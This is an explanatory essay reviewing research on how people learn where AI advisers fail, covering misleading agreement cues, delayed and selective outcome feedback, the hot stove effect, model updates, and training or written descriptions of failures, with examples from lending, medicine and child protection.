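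If a person is right only half the time, any adviser, good or bad, will agree with them on half the questions. This was true of the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that each student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong, so the always-right and always-wrong models each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. When the experiments hid the outcomes, the students couldn't use agreement to tell the models apart either, so the results may underestimate how well people usually judge an AI without feedback.

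Agreement wouldn't have helped much on these questions anyway. When students said they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. A perfect model would have agreed with them on 55% of those questions, and a model that was always wrong on 45%. The questions were unusually tricky, but people often turn to an AI when a question is hard.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people also judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Workers gave an answer, saw a simulated model's prediction and could then change their answer. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 cases, though the majority answer had been wrong on six. Each of three versions of the model was right on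 14 of the 20, but the researchers had set the predictions so that workers agreed with them 45%, 67% or 90% of the time, depending on the version.

Workers saw no outcomes. The next ten cases were harder, and all three versions of the model made the same predictions on them. Workers who had agreed with the model more often before were more likely to switch to its answer on these cases. The groups with the lowest and highest agreement differed by about half a standard deviation. Workers who had agreed more also thought the model was more accurate, although all three versions were equally good, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

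### A shared blind spot

Agreement is least reliable as a sign that an AI is right when the user and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor feels sure of her predictions for 100 patients and compares them with those of two AI systems. She doesn't realise that she misjudges patients who live alone. System A makes the same mistake. System B gets those patients right but is wrong about patients with missing blood tests, whom she judges correctly.

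| Patients | Number | Doctor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 60 | Right | Right | Right |
| Living alone | 20 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Missing blood tests | 20 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Agreement with the doctor | | | 100% | 60% |
| Actual accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the doctor judges A and B by how often they agree with her, she will think that A is perfect and that B is right only 60% of the time, when both are right 80% of the time. She also won't notice that A fails on patients who live alone, because she makes the same mistakes. B will seem to fail both on those patients and on patients with missing blood tests, but she is the one who is wrong about the patients who live alone. If she overrides B whenever they disagree, she will be right about 80 of the 100 patients, the same as if she had worked alone. If she overrode it only when blood tests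 were missing, she would be right about all 100.

So agreement leads her to prefer the system that can't help her. Outcome feedback would show her A's mistakes, B's mistakes and her own. Lu and Yin also warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that could correct them.

Even a little information about accuracy can stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment with 466 workers, Lu and Yin told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, workers relied more on the model with the higher score, and how often they had agreed with it no longer made a significant difference. An overall score for each system would correct the doctor's estimates of 100% and 60%. But she still wouldn't know which patients each system gets wrong, and she might still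 override B for patients who live alone.

In a third experiment, the researchers varied how sure people felt when they agreed and disagreed with the model, again without any feedback. Disagreeing on cases they felt sure about made people rely on the model less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed. This could be a problem for beginners, who might notice what looks like an obvious mistake and still defer to the AI. The finding is less secure than the others because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

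### Comparing studies with and without feedback

If outcomes matter this much, people and AI should work better together in experiments that show them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for this pattern in 74 earlier studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had previously done a meta-analysis of the same studies and found that people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone.

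Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition. Three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over the trials, and none varied whether people got feedback. The typical study had a single session and no practice. The median number of trials was 30, which is often too few to reveal a rare failure. Another review, which Berger and colleagues cite, found feedback in only 6 of 124 studies.

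They measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, which here is the difference, in standard deviations, between how well people and the AI did together and how well the better of the two did alone. A negative value can mean that the AI made people perform worse, or that people improved with its help but would have done better still by always accepting its answer. The table gives the estimates with their 95% credible intervals.

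| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those in which the AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

The clearest result is for explanations without feedback, where people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero and it is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations alone. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only if people can check the AI's reliability against outcomes. This is plausible because a convincing explanation for a wrong answer may mislead someone who never finds out that it was wrong.

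The comparison can't show that feedback caused the difference, because the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. For example, the original meta-analysis found positive synergy when people were better than the AI at the task. If researchers who gave feedback tended to choose tasks that people are good at, their studies would show more synergy even if the feedback did nothing. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each characteristic from the original meta-analysis in turn, and found the same pattern. But this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and with only ten feedback studies, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

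The analysis might also understate the effect of feedback, because most studies report only average performance, which includes the early trials when people had barely begun to learn. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual trials, only people who had informative signals to go on learned to follow an AI that was better than they were.

### Experiments that vary feedback

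To measure the effect of feedback, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, as Jones and colleagues did in their third experiment. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, had already done this in two experiments with a total of 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely each of 12 speed-dating couples was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again, saw an AI's prediction for each and could revise their estimates. Half of the groups found out after each revision what the couple had decided. Some groups also saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple.

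The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far someone moved towards the AI as a share of the distance between them:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate).

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has given its advice a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had no consistent effect.

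Accuracy improved less. The AI was better than most participants, so everyone's errors shrank once they saw its predictions, by 15% to 17% in the groups without feedback and by 19% to 22% in the groups with it. The extra improvement was statistically significant in one experiment but not in the other. Explanations didn't work any better when people also got feedback. This counts against the pattern that Berger and colleagues found across studies, although explanations other than bar charts might do better.

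Feedback seems to have made people rely on the AI more without making them better at choosing when to rely on it. In all six groups, seeing the AI's prediction improved 57% to 59% of the estimates and worsened 21% to 24%. Both the improvements and the setbacks were larger with feedback. When an estimate got worse, its error grew by 71% to 74% with feedback, compared with 61% to 68% without. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with the AI, because people who see that every outcome is a yes or no may start giving more extreme estimates, which reduces the error of good guesses and increases that of bad ones.

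When following the AI made people's estimates worse, they gave its advice less weight for the next couple, but only if they had seen the outcome. Ahn and colleagues also conclude that feedback made reliance grow from one couple to the next, but their analysis supports this less clearly. It mainly shows that people who relied heavily on the AI for one couple tended to do so for the next.

Feedback can also improve decisions by teaching people the task itself. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes learning from an AI, which improves a person's own judgement, from learning about it, which helps her decide how much weight to give its advice. In the experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with help from different models. Models that showed their rules, especially simple ones, improved people's later predictions without help. Opaque or more complex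 models did more to stop people from discounting good advice. In the speed-dating experiments, participants made all their unaided estimates before seeing any outcomes, so the results can't show whether feedback improved their own judgement of couples as well as their use of the AI.

The experiments by Ahn and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues measured how much people relied on an AI, not whether they could predict its mistakes. The experiment with Vicki did compare people's predictions of Vicki's failures with and without feedback, but it was very small.

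## Late, partial and ambiguous outcomes in real use

In most of the experiments with feedback, people saw a clear outcome within seconds of each decision. Doctors, loan officers and social workers rarely do. They may wait months or years for an outcome, see it for only some of their cases, or be unable to tell from it whether the AI was right. The developer may also have changed the system before the outcome is known.

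### Delay

In breast screening, an AI's false alarms usually come to light sooner than the cancers it misses. When it flags a healthy woman's mammogram, further tests usually clear her within weeks, but a missed cancer may go undetected until the patient notices a lump or has her next screening, one to three years later. Suppose an AI raises 300 false alarms and misses 10 cancers in its first few months. By then, the radiologist may have learned of nearly all the false alarms but only one or two of the misses. She could easily conclude that the AI is too cautious and that she can rely on it when it finds nothing.

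With loans, the delay can make the AI look worse than it is. A borrower can default within months, but the lender can't be sure he will repay a three-year loan until the term ends. If she checks after six months and counts only the loans whose outcomes are known, nearly all of those the AI recommended will look like mistakes.

Users also make many decisions before they see any outcomes. Someone who handles ten cases a week and waits two years for each outcome will have decided about 1,000 cases before the first one arrives.

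When several decisions contribute to one result, it is also hard to tell which of them caused it. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose a worker in the box game accepts the AI's labels for seven boxes and then sees only her total. She earns 28 cents if all seven were right and 8 cents if one was wrong. If she earns 8 cents, she knows the AI mislabeled a box, but not which one. She can still find the failure region by noticing that her total tends to be lower when the set includes a small circle, but she has to remember what was in each set.

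Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a harder version of this problem in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They analysed the decisions of 26 video game players, who each commanded five aircraft in six simulated naval battles. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another how many should attack the enemy's. Players made up to seven decisions in each battle and saw their final score at the end.

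Neither adviser was always right, so players did best by overriding some recommendations. The defence adviser tended to send out several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored higher when they sent defenders later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad battle, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defence. They were less likely to switch after a good battle. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions, and which adviser, had caused their losses.

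The researchers counted changes in strategy, so the study doesn't show how often players blamed the wrong adviser. They asked players after each battle whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but they haven't analysed the answers. Some players changed their defence after a bad battle, especially those whose defence had matched the adviser's recommendation. Players could see both sides' scores during the battle, and no comparison group received quicker feedback, so their difficulty may have come more from having two advisers and many overlapping decisions than from the delay.

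### Outcomes that appear only after some decisions

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if she makes the loan, and an employer sees how well someone does the job only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both examples. Researchers who train and test AI on records of such decisions call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the people who use the AI, because they get selective feedback, meaning they see outcomes for only some of their decisions.

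Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The AI approves 600, of whom 60 default, and declines 400, of whom 200 would have repaid. It is wrong about 260 people, or 26%. A lender who follows all its recommendations sees an error rate of only 10%, because she sees outcomes only for the 600 loans she makes. She never finds out that the AI was wrong about half of the people it declined.

She may also be badly wrong about where the AI fails. Suppose it treats irregular income as a sign of risk and so declines most self-employed applicants, although nearly all of them would have repaid.

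| Applicants | Approved | Defaulted | Declined | Would have repaid | Error rate the lender sees | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 30 | 1 | 160 | 150 | 3% | 79% |
| Everyone else | 570 | 59 | 240 | 50 | 10% | 13% |
| All | 600 | 60 | 400 | 200 | 10% | 26% |

The AI is wrong about four in five self-employed applicants, but the lender may think it is at its best with this group because she sees one default among its 30 borrowers. Another 1,000 applicants would only make her more confident in the same mistake.

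From the loans alone, she can work out only a range for the AI's error rate. If none of the 400 people it declined would have repaid, it is wrong 6% of the time, and if all of them would have, it is wrong 46% of the time. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for judging algorithms from records like these. To get a single error rate, researchers have to assume that declined applicants would have had similar outcomes to approved applicants with the same recorded details. This assumption can fail if a decision-maker, such as a judge, acted on something that isn't in the records.

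The lender can uncover some of the hidden mistakes by lending to some of the people the AI declined. Suppose she lends to 40 of the 400. If she chooses them at random, about 20 will repay, and she will correctly estimate that the AI is wrong about half of the people it declines. But she will probably choose the applicants who look safest to her. If 32 of these repay, she may conclude that the AI is wrong about 80% of the people it declines. Choosing at random avoids this bias, but about 20 of the 40 loans will default.

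Comparing colleagues' decisions may be a cheaper way to learn whether applicants the AI would decline would have repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an applicant who gets no loan from one person might have got one from another. Suppose two loan officers each see 1,000 similar applicants. One follows the AI, makes 600 loans and has 60 defaults. The other makes the same kinds of loans plus 100 more, and has 90 defaults. About 30 of the extra 100 borrowers defaulted, so about 70 repaid even though the AI would have declined them. The officers can't learn this way about applicants they would both turn away, and neither could make the comparison from her own cases alone.

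### Evidence from child protection

Courts and child protection agencies have the same problem as the lender. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that courts can see whether a defendant commits another offence or misses a hearing only if they release the defendant before trial. In child protection, some outcomes, such as a move to foster care, appear only if the agency investigates the family. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same pattern at child maltreatment hotlines.

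In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment in one US county, where small teams of social workers decide each morning which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases in the trial, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. The score predicted the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

Workers in this county would have found it hard to use outcomes to learn where the algorithm failed. They had to wait up to two years to know whether a prediction was right. The agency investigated only about 30% of reports and had no contact with many of the other families. Each team's members changed from day to day, and a separate investigator visited the family. A worker who wrongly left a family alone might find out only if someone reported them again. In California, Grimon and Mills found that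 most children whose maltreatment was confirmed for the first time had been reported before but not investigated.

The algorithm still helped. Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about as many families as before. The researchers could measure this because hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Workers didn't simply follow the score. Notes from the team discussions suggest it drew their attention to information it didn't capture, such as recent changes in the family. Workers can therefore use an algorithm well without first using outcomes to learn where it fails.

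*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) tested more directly whether workers can spot an algorithm's mistakes. A hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a similar risk score in 2016, but a technical fault meant the system sometimes calculated it from incorrect data. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers had seen and done.

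Some scores were so high that workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of these cases overall, but 57% of those that should have had a lower score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When they investigated, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that workers chose not to investigate.

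This is evidence that experienced workers can override an algorithm in the right places, though they still investigated most of the cases with wrongly high scores. It is weak evidence that they learned where the algorithm fails. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the result to the workers' access to the original phone call and to the county's records, where the correct data was available. Workers had also made these decisions before the score existed. They could recognise that a score looked wrong for a particular family without knowing about the fault or which cases it affected. The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the algorithm should have shown, but even the intended score could have been wrong about the child.

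De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of courts in Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. So people may catch one kind of bad advice at work and miss another. None of this field research followed individual users over time to test whether learning the outcomes improved their sense of where the advice was wrong.

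### The hot stove effect

A user who stops relying on an AI for some type of case may also stop finding out whether it gets those cases right. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on one type of case, and users stop using it for those cases if it fails the first time. One user in five will stop, and these users will never learn that they were too pessimistic because they never see it succeed. If the AI is instead right only 20% of the time, one user in five will see it succeed the first time and keep using it, but will soon discover how often it fails.

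More careful users can also give up on a good AI. Suppose a worker in the box game thinks the AI is right about large squares 85% of the time, and gives this belief the weight of four cases. If it fails on any of the first three large squares, her estimate will fall below the 80% break-even point. Even if the AI is right about large squares 90% of the time, 27% of workers will see a failure among the first three. If overriding hides whether the AI was right, these workers will keep overriding it and lose an average of 2 cents on each large square.

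*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if people use something less after a bad start instead of giving it up. Suppose users try an AI on two cases. If it gets both right, they use it for ten more, and otherwise for only one more. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the success rates users see will average about 74%, because those who start badly see too few later successes to offset the early failures.

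This can happen even to a perfect Bayesian learner. Denrell shows that such learners are right on average, but that most can still end up too pessimistic. In one of his simulations, half of the options were good and half were bad, but about 58% of learners came to believe theirs was bad.

Excess pessimism lasts only when rejecting the AI's advice hides the outcome. In lending, this depends on what the AI recommends.

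| The AI's recommendation | The lender's response | Does she see an outcome? | Mistaken belief that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts it and lends | Yes | |
| Approve | Overrides it and declines | No | That the AI is worse than it is |
| Decline | Accepts it and declines | No | That the AI is better than it is |
| Decline | Overrides it and lends | Yes | |

A lender who distrusts the AI's approvals of young applicants may turn them all down and never learn that they would have repaid. If she trusts its rejections of self-employed applicants, she may also never learn that it is wrong about them. She can underestimate the AI's accuracy on young applicants and overestimate it on self-employed ones for years.

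The hot stove effect disappears if people see the outcome whatever they decide. In a computer game in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), 88 students had to learn which imaginary beans were good to eat. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and no simple rule could separate the good from the bad. Students found out whether a bean was good only if they ate it. Afterwards, they correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones, because they had avoided some good beans and never discovered their mistake.

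In a second experiment with 208 students, some also saw what would have happened if they had eaten the beans they avoided. These students learned about good and bad beans equally well, so seeing every outcome removed the bias, but they were no more accurate overall than the other students. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues found that a small neural network separated good from bad perfectly when they corrected it after every trial.

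Even students who saw every outcome had another bias. They tended to call a new bean bad when it was equally similar to good and bad beans they had seen. If people treat an AI's mistakes the same way, they will expect it to fail in more kinds of cases than it does.

A similar result comes from research on trust in other people. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked participants to watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in a game with money. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. They were less cynical if they found out how every stranger behaved, but not if they found out only about those they had trusted.

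These experiments involved beans and strangers, so we can only infer that the same thing happens with AI. The inference is strongest where users have to rely on the AI to find out whether it is right. It is weaker for a doctor who rejects the AI's diagnosis and later learns what the patient had, because she can still see whether the AI was right as long as she keeps reading its diagnoses.

A user can also avoid the bias by deciding in advance to try the AI on, say, 20 cases of each type, whatever happens in the first few. If she cuts back but still uses it occasionally, the bias fades as she sees more outcomes. Denrell and March found that slower learning also helps, because a few early failures are then less likely to put someone off. The slow updating described earlier may therefore keep some users from giving up on a good AI too soon, though it also makes them slower to give up on a bad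 one.

### Outcomes with more than one explanation

Even a prompt and visible outcome may not show whether the AI was right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes a good outcome from a good decision, since outcomes also depend on chance. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 10% chance of returning to hospital, and recommends against a follow-up programme. About ten will return. A doctor who counts these as mistakes is blaming the AI for results that no AI could have avoided with the same information, and she may look for a failure region where there isn't one.

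The doctor's own decisions can also change the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* treats this as a central difficulty in judging algorithms, because people see what happened after their decision but not what would have happened after a different one. Suppose the AI predicts that 100 patients will return to hospital, and 60 of them would do so without help. The doctor puts all 100 on the follow-up programme, which halves the number who return, from 60 to 30. She sees 70 patients who didn't return and may think the AI was wrong about all of them, when it was wrong about only 40. A more effective programme would make the AI seem wrong even more often.

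A decision can also make an algorithm look better than it is. In child protection, a high score may lead an agency to investigate a family more closely, find more problems and place the child in foster care, so the prediction comes true partly because of the score. Foster care is only a proxy for maltreatment, which is what the agency wants to prevent. Grimon and Mills explain that the developers chose it because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records, although it depends partly on workers' judgement.

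Experts may also disagree about the right answer. A cancer that appears a year after a clear mammogram may have been visible on the scan, or it may have grown since. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of scans, and the specialists who check its answers are right about 90%. If there are only two possible answers and their mistakes are independent, the AI and the specialists will disagree on 14% of scans. The AI will seem wrong on all of these, but the specialists will be wrong on about two-thirds of them. A user who trusts the specialists completely would then learn mostly where the specialists fail.

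### Updates that move the failure region

When a developer updates an AI, what users have learned about it can become out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues measured how well an update preserves this knowledge by taking the cases the old version got right and calculating the share that the new version also gets right.

Suppose a worker in the box game has learned to override the AI on small circles, the only boxes it gets wrong, and so earns 3.6 cents a trial. An update then fixes the small circles but makes the AI wrong about large red squares, which make up 5% of boxes. The AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the worker earns only 2.6 cents a trial until she notices the change, because she needlessly overrides the AI on small circles and is penalized for accepting its answers on large red squares. If the update had instead left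 the AI wrong about half of the small circles and nothing else, she would still earn 3.6 cents a trial without changing anything.

The same problem appeared in a laboratory experiment with the box game, where workers performed worse after updates that made the AI more accurate but introduced mistakes in new places. These workers saw outcomes promptly, so they at least had a chance to notice the change and adapt.

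When outcomes arrive late, the user may learn about a failure region that no longer exists. Suppose a system is updated every six months and its outcomes take two years to arrive. Today's outcomes then come from a version that is four updates old. Giving more weight to recent outcomes helps much less here, because even the newest ones come from an old version. To interpret them, the user would need to know which version made each recommendation and whether the current version is likely to make the same mistakes.

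### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, people get prompt, accurate feedback on cases like those they will face later, so their intuitions tend to improve with experience. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading, and experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

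Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between. Many of them did develop typhoid, probably because he had infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

The coloured-dots experiment was a kind learning environment, because people saw after every trial whether the AI had been right, and the AI never changed. A single AI can be kind to learn about in some cases and wicked in others. After ten years, a lender may know fairly well which borrowers the AI wrongly approves, because she has seen thousands of them default. She may feel just as sure about the applicants it declines, although she has hardly ever found out whether they would have repaid.

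## Supplementing outcomes with training, test cases and descriptions of failures

A company that builds or uses an AI often has records that no single user sees. It can use them to let users practise on chosen cases, tell them where the AI fails, mix cases with known answers into their work, or check the recommendations they rejected. These measures help only if users then override the AI in the right places, which takes more than knowing where it fails.

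### Practice with chosen examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people where an AI fails with nine examples. An algorithm picked the examples by simulating a learner who starts with a rule of thumb, such as using the AI whenever she feels unsure. Each example teaches her whether to use the AI on similar cases, and she keeps her old rule for all other cases. The algorithm tries each available example with different limits on which cases count as similar. It keeps the combination that would prevent the most mistakes, then looks for the next one.

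In the version the researchers used with people, the best choice had to be the same for every case within an example's limits, so a lesson about plants couldn't apply to a topic where it would be wrong. Under that condition, they prove that the chosen examples prevent at least 63% as many of the simulated learner's mistakes as the best possible set of the same size would.

They then trained 50 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, such as plants, films and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Workers answered each of the nine questions themselves, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They also saw one question just inside the lesson's limits, one just outside, and ten words typical of the questions inside. Finally, they wrote down a rule. Their rules stayed on screen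 during a 15-question test without feedback, in which the AI got 8 questions wrong. For each question, workers could answer themselves or let the AI answer without seeing what it would say.

Of the 50 workers, 25 wrote the right lessons, for example that the AI was bad at questions about plants. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One of them wrote an over-fitted rule, like the box-game worker's early one, deciding that the AI was bad at comparing release dates when it failed on all questions about films. The remaining 11 wrote nothing relevant. In a comparison group, which had examples from a different algorithm and no information about how far each lesson extended, only 14 of 50 wrote the right lessons.

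Even workers with the right lessons often failed to apply them. The AI averaged 53% on the questions they gave it, compared with the 47% expected if they had picked questions at random. These averages imply that they let the AI answer about 60% of the questions it would get right and nearly half of those it would get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people can misapply even a rule that they wrote themselves and can see on the screen. Some workers may also have let the AI answer to avoid reading the passage.

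Workers with the right lessons scored higher overall than those with the wrong ones (63% against 54%). But most of the gap came from questions they answered themselves, so they may have been more careful readers. Trained workers as a group scored about the same as untrained workers (58%), but the untrained workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the experiment can't show how much the training helped.

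The main objection to this kind of training is that someone must already know where the AI fails. The algorithm needs a set of cases with known answers, and it works much better if it also has information about where the user goes wrong. In one set of simulations with 30 examples, learners ended about 6 percentage points below a perfect user when the algorithm had this information and about 13 points below when it didn't, compared with 17 points below without training.

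Real failure regions may also be hard to teach. Mozannar and colleagues first looked for them in a real question-answering model, but found only a few small ones. The model did badly on one group of questions that had no theme they could identify. They built the simulated AI partly so they could tell whether a lesson was right.

### Written descriptions of failures

Telling users when an AI fails may be quicker than letting them work it out from outcomes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this approach with 225 online workers in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each worker spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another had a simulated AI, and a third had the AI and written descriptions of its weaknesses.

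Each worker labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 from two failure regions. A statement appeared next to each item from these regions, for example that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of case, so workers didn't have to remember or recognise the regions. The table shows how workers with statements did.

| Task | Failure regions | Accuracy in the failure regions | Accuracy at the start | Change over 30 items |
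|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | No clear improvement | Similar to workers with the AI alone | Rose by about 18 points |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear improvement | Higher than workers without AI | No clear change |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Improved for woodpeckers only | Higher than workers with the AI alone | Rose by about 9 points |

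The woodpecker results are the best evidence that a statement can lead people to override the AI where it is wrong. Workers with the AI alone did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Workers who also saw the statements avoided this, so they could evidently tell the two woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look.

Warnings can fail, as they did with the hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but weren't sure whether to override it. Since a review could only be real or fake, choosing the opposite of every answer that came with a warning would have made them right on 7 of the 10 instead of 3. Telling them to do this might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

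With the satellite images, people had little to gain, because they were right about 90% of the time without any help.

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that people learned faster with the statements. Accuracy rose significantly over the 30 items in two of the three groups that had statements and in none of the groups without them. But this doesn't show that those groups improved faster, and in the bird task accuracy rose at a similar rate with and without statements. The researchers also don't describe any step in which workers saw the right answers, so any improvement probably came from getting used to the statements or the task rather than from learning from outcomes.

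Overall, workers given the statements did significantly better on reviews and birds than people working alone, but not significantly better than people given the AI without statements. Each group had only about 23 people after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the statements.

Explaining why an AI fails might help people more than giving them an accuracy figure, especially with cases that the description doesn't mention. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Rieger and others whose title states the finding, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. In such a task, a person keeps adjusting a system as conditions change, which is closer to some real jobs than labelling pictures is. Better performance alone doesn't show that people overrode the AI at the right times, since an explanation could also make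 them pay more attention to the task.

### Knowing that the AI will fail, and doing better

A user may know that an AI will probably get a maths problem wrong and still be unable to solve it herself. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* therefore measures how well people predict a language model's failures separately from how many questions they get right with its help. Teaching people the model's failure patterns improved their predictions but not their accuracy when using it. The paper also describes a 2023 system by Mozannar and colleagues that used similar teaching. It improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition model but not with a language model on exam questions.

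In the box game, a worker who overrode Marvin always got the right answer. A warning is less useful to someone who has no better source, although it may still stop them from acting on a bad answer.

As with chosen examples, someone has to find the failure regions before they can be described. *Teaching People LLM's Errors* uses two measures to decide whether a type of case is worth a warning. The first is coverage, the type's share of all the AI's errors, and the second is its ratio of wrong to right answers. If an AI makes 100 errors in total, and gets 20 questions of one type wrong and 40 right, that type has a coverage of 20% and a ratio of 0.5.

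The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 school maths problems, looking for types with an error ratio of at least 0.5. Five types met this standard for the older GPT-3.5, together covering 38% of its errors, but only one did for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11%. The analysis left out one type of problem with 0% accuracy, which would have been an obvious one to warn people about. Even so, the comparison suggests that a better model may have fewer failure regions worth describing.

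Software can find some of the patterns in an AI's mistakes. One method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to recovering the patterns the researchers already knew about. The 2023 system's method, which first groups similar questions, did not come close. Teaching people an inaccurate pattern could easily do harm, since they would override good answers and still accept bad ones.

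An accurate description can also go out of date when the AI changes. Cabrera and colleagues point out that developers can rewrite the descriptions with each update, so users needn't discover every change for themselves. They add that a developer might describe a known failure instead of fixing it because a fix may need expensive new data and can cause failures elsewhere.

### Accuracy on similar cases

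If a failure region is too complicated to describe in a sentence, software can recognise it for the user. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used a real AI that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree had 517 nodes, too many for anyone to learn. But it sorted people into groups, so the researchers could show users how accurate the AI had been for similar people, alongside its overall accuracy of 80%.

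The 272 participants made 10 practice decisions and 40 paid ones, and found out after each whether they had been right. The table shows how they did on the paid decisions, on which the AI alone would have scored 80%.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
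| The prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. People who saw only the predictions did not, even though they got feedback on every decision. This is some evidence that 50 outcomes may not be enough to learn a complicated error boundary without a useful cue.

The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, participants who saw either kind of figure overrode the AI more often when the figure was low, but accepted more of its mistakes when the figure was high. The decision tree was right about the AI's mistakes only 66% of the time, and participants saw too few misleading figures to learn much about when to distrust them.

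### Cases with known answers

An employer can also mix cases with known answers into normal work and immediately show the user whether the AI was right. But if the employer picks these cases at random from that work, the user will learn nothing from most of them about where the AI fails.

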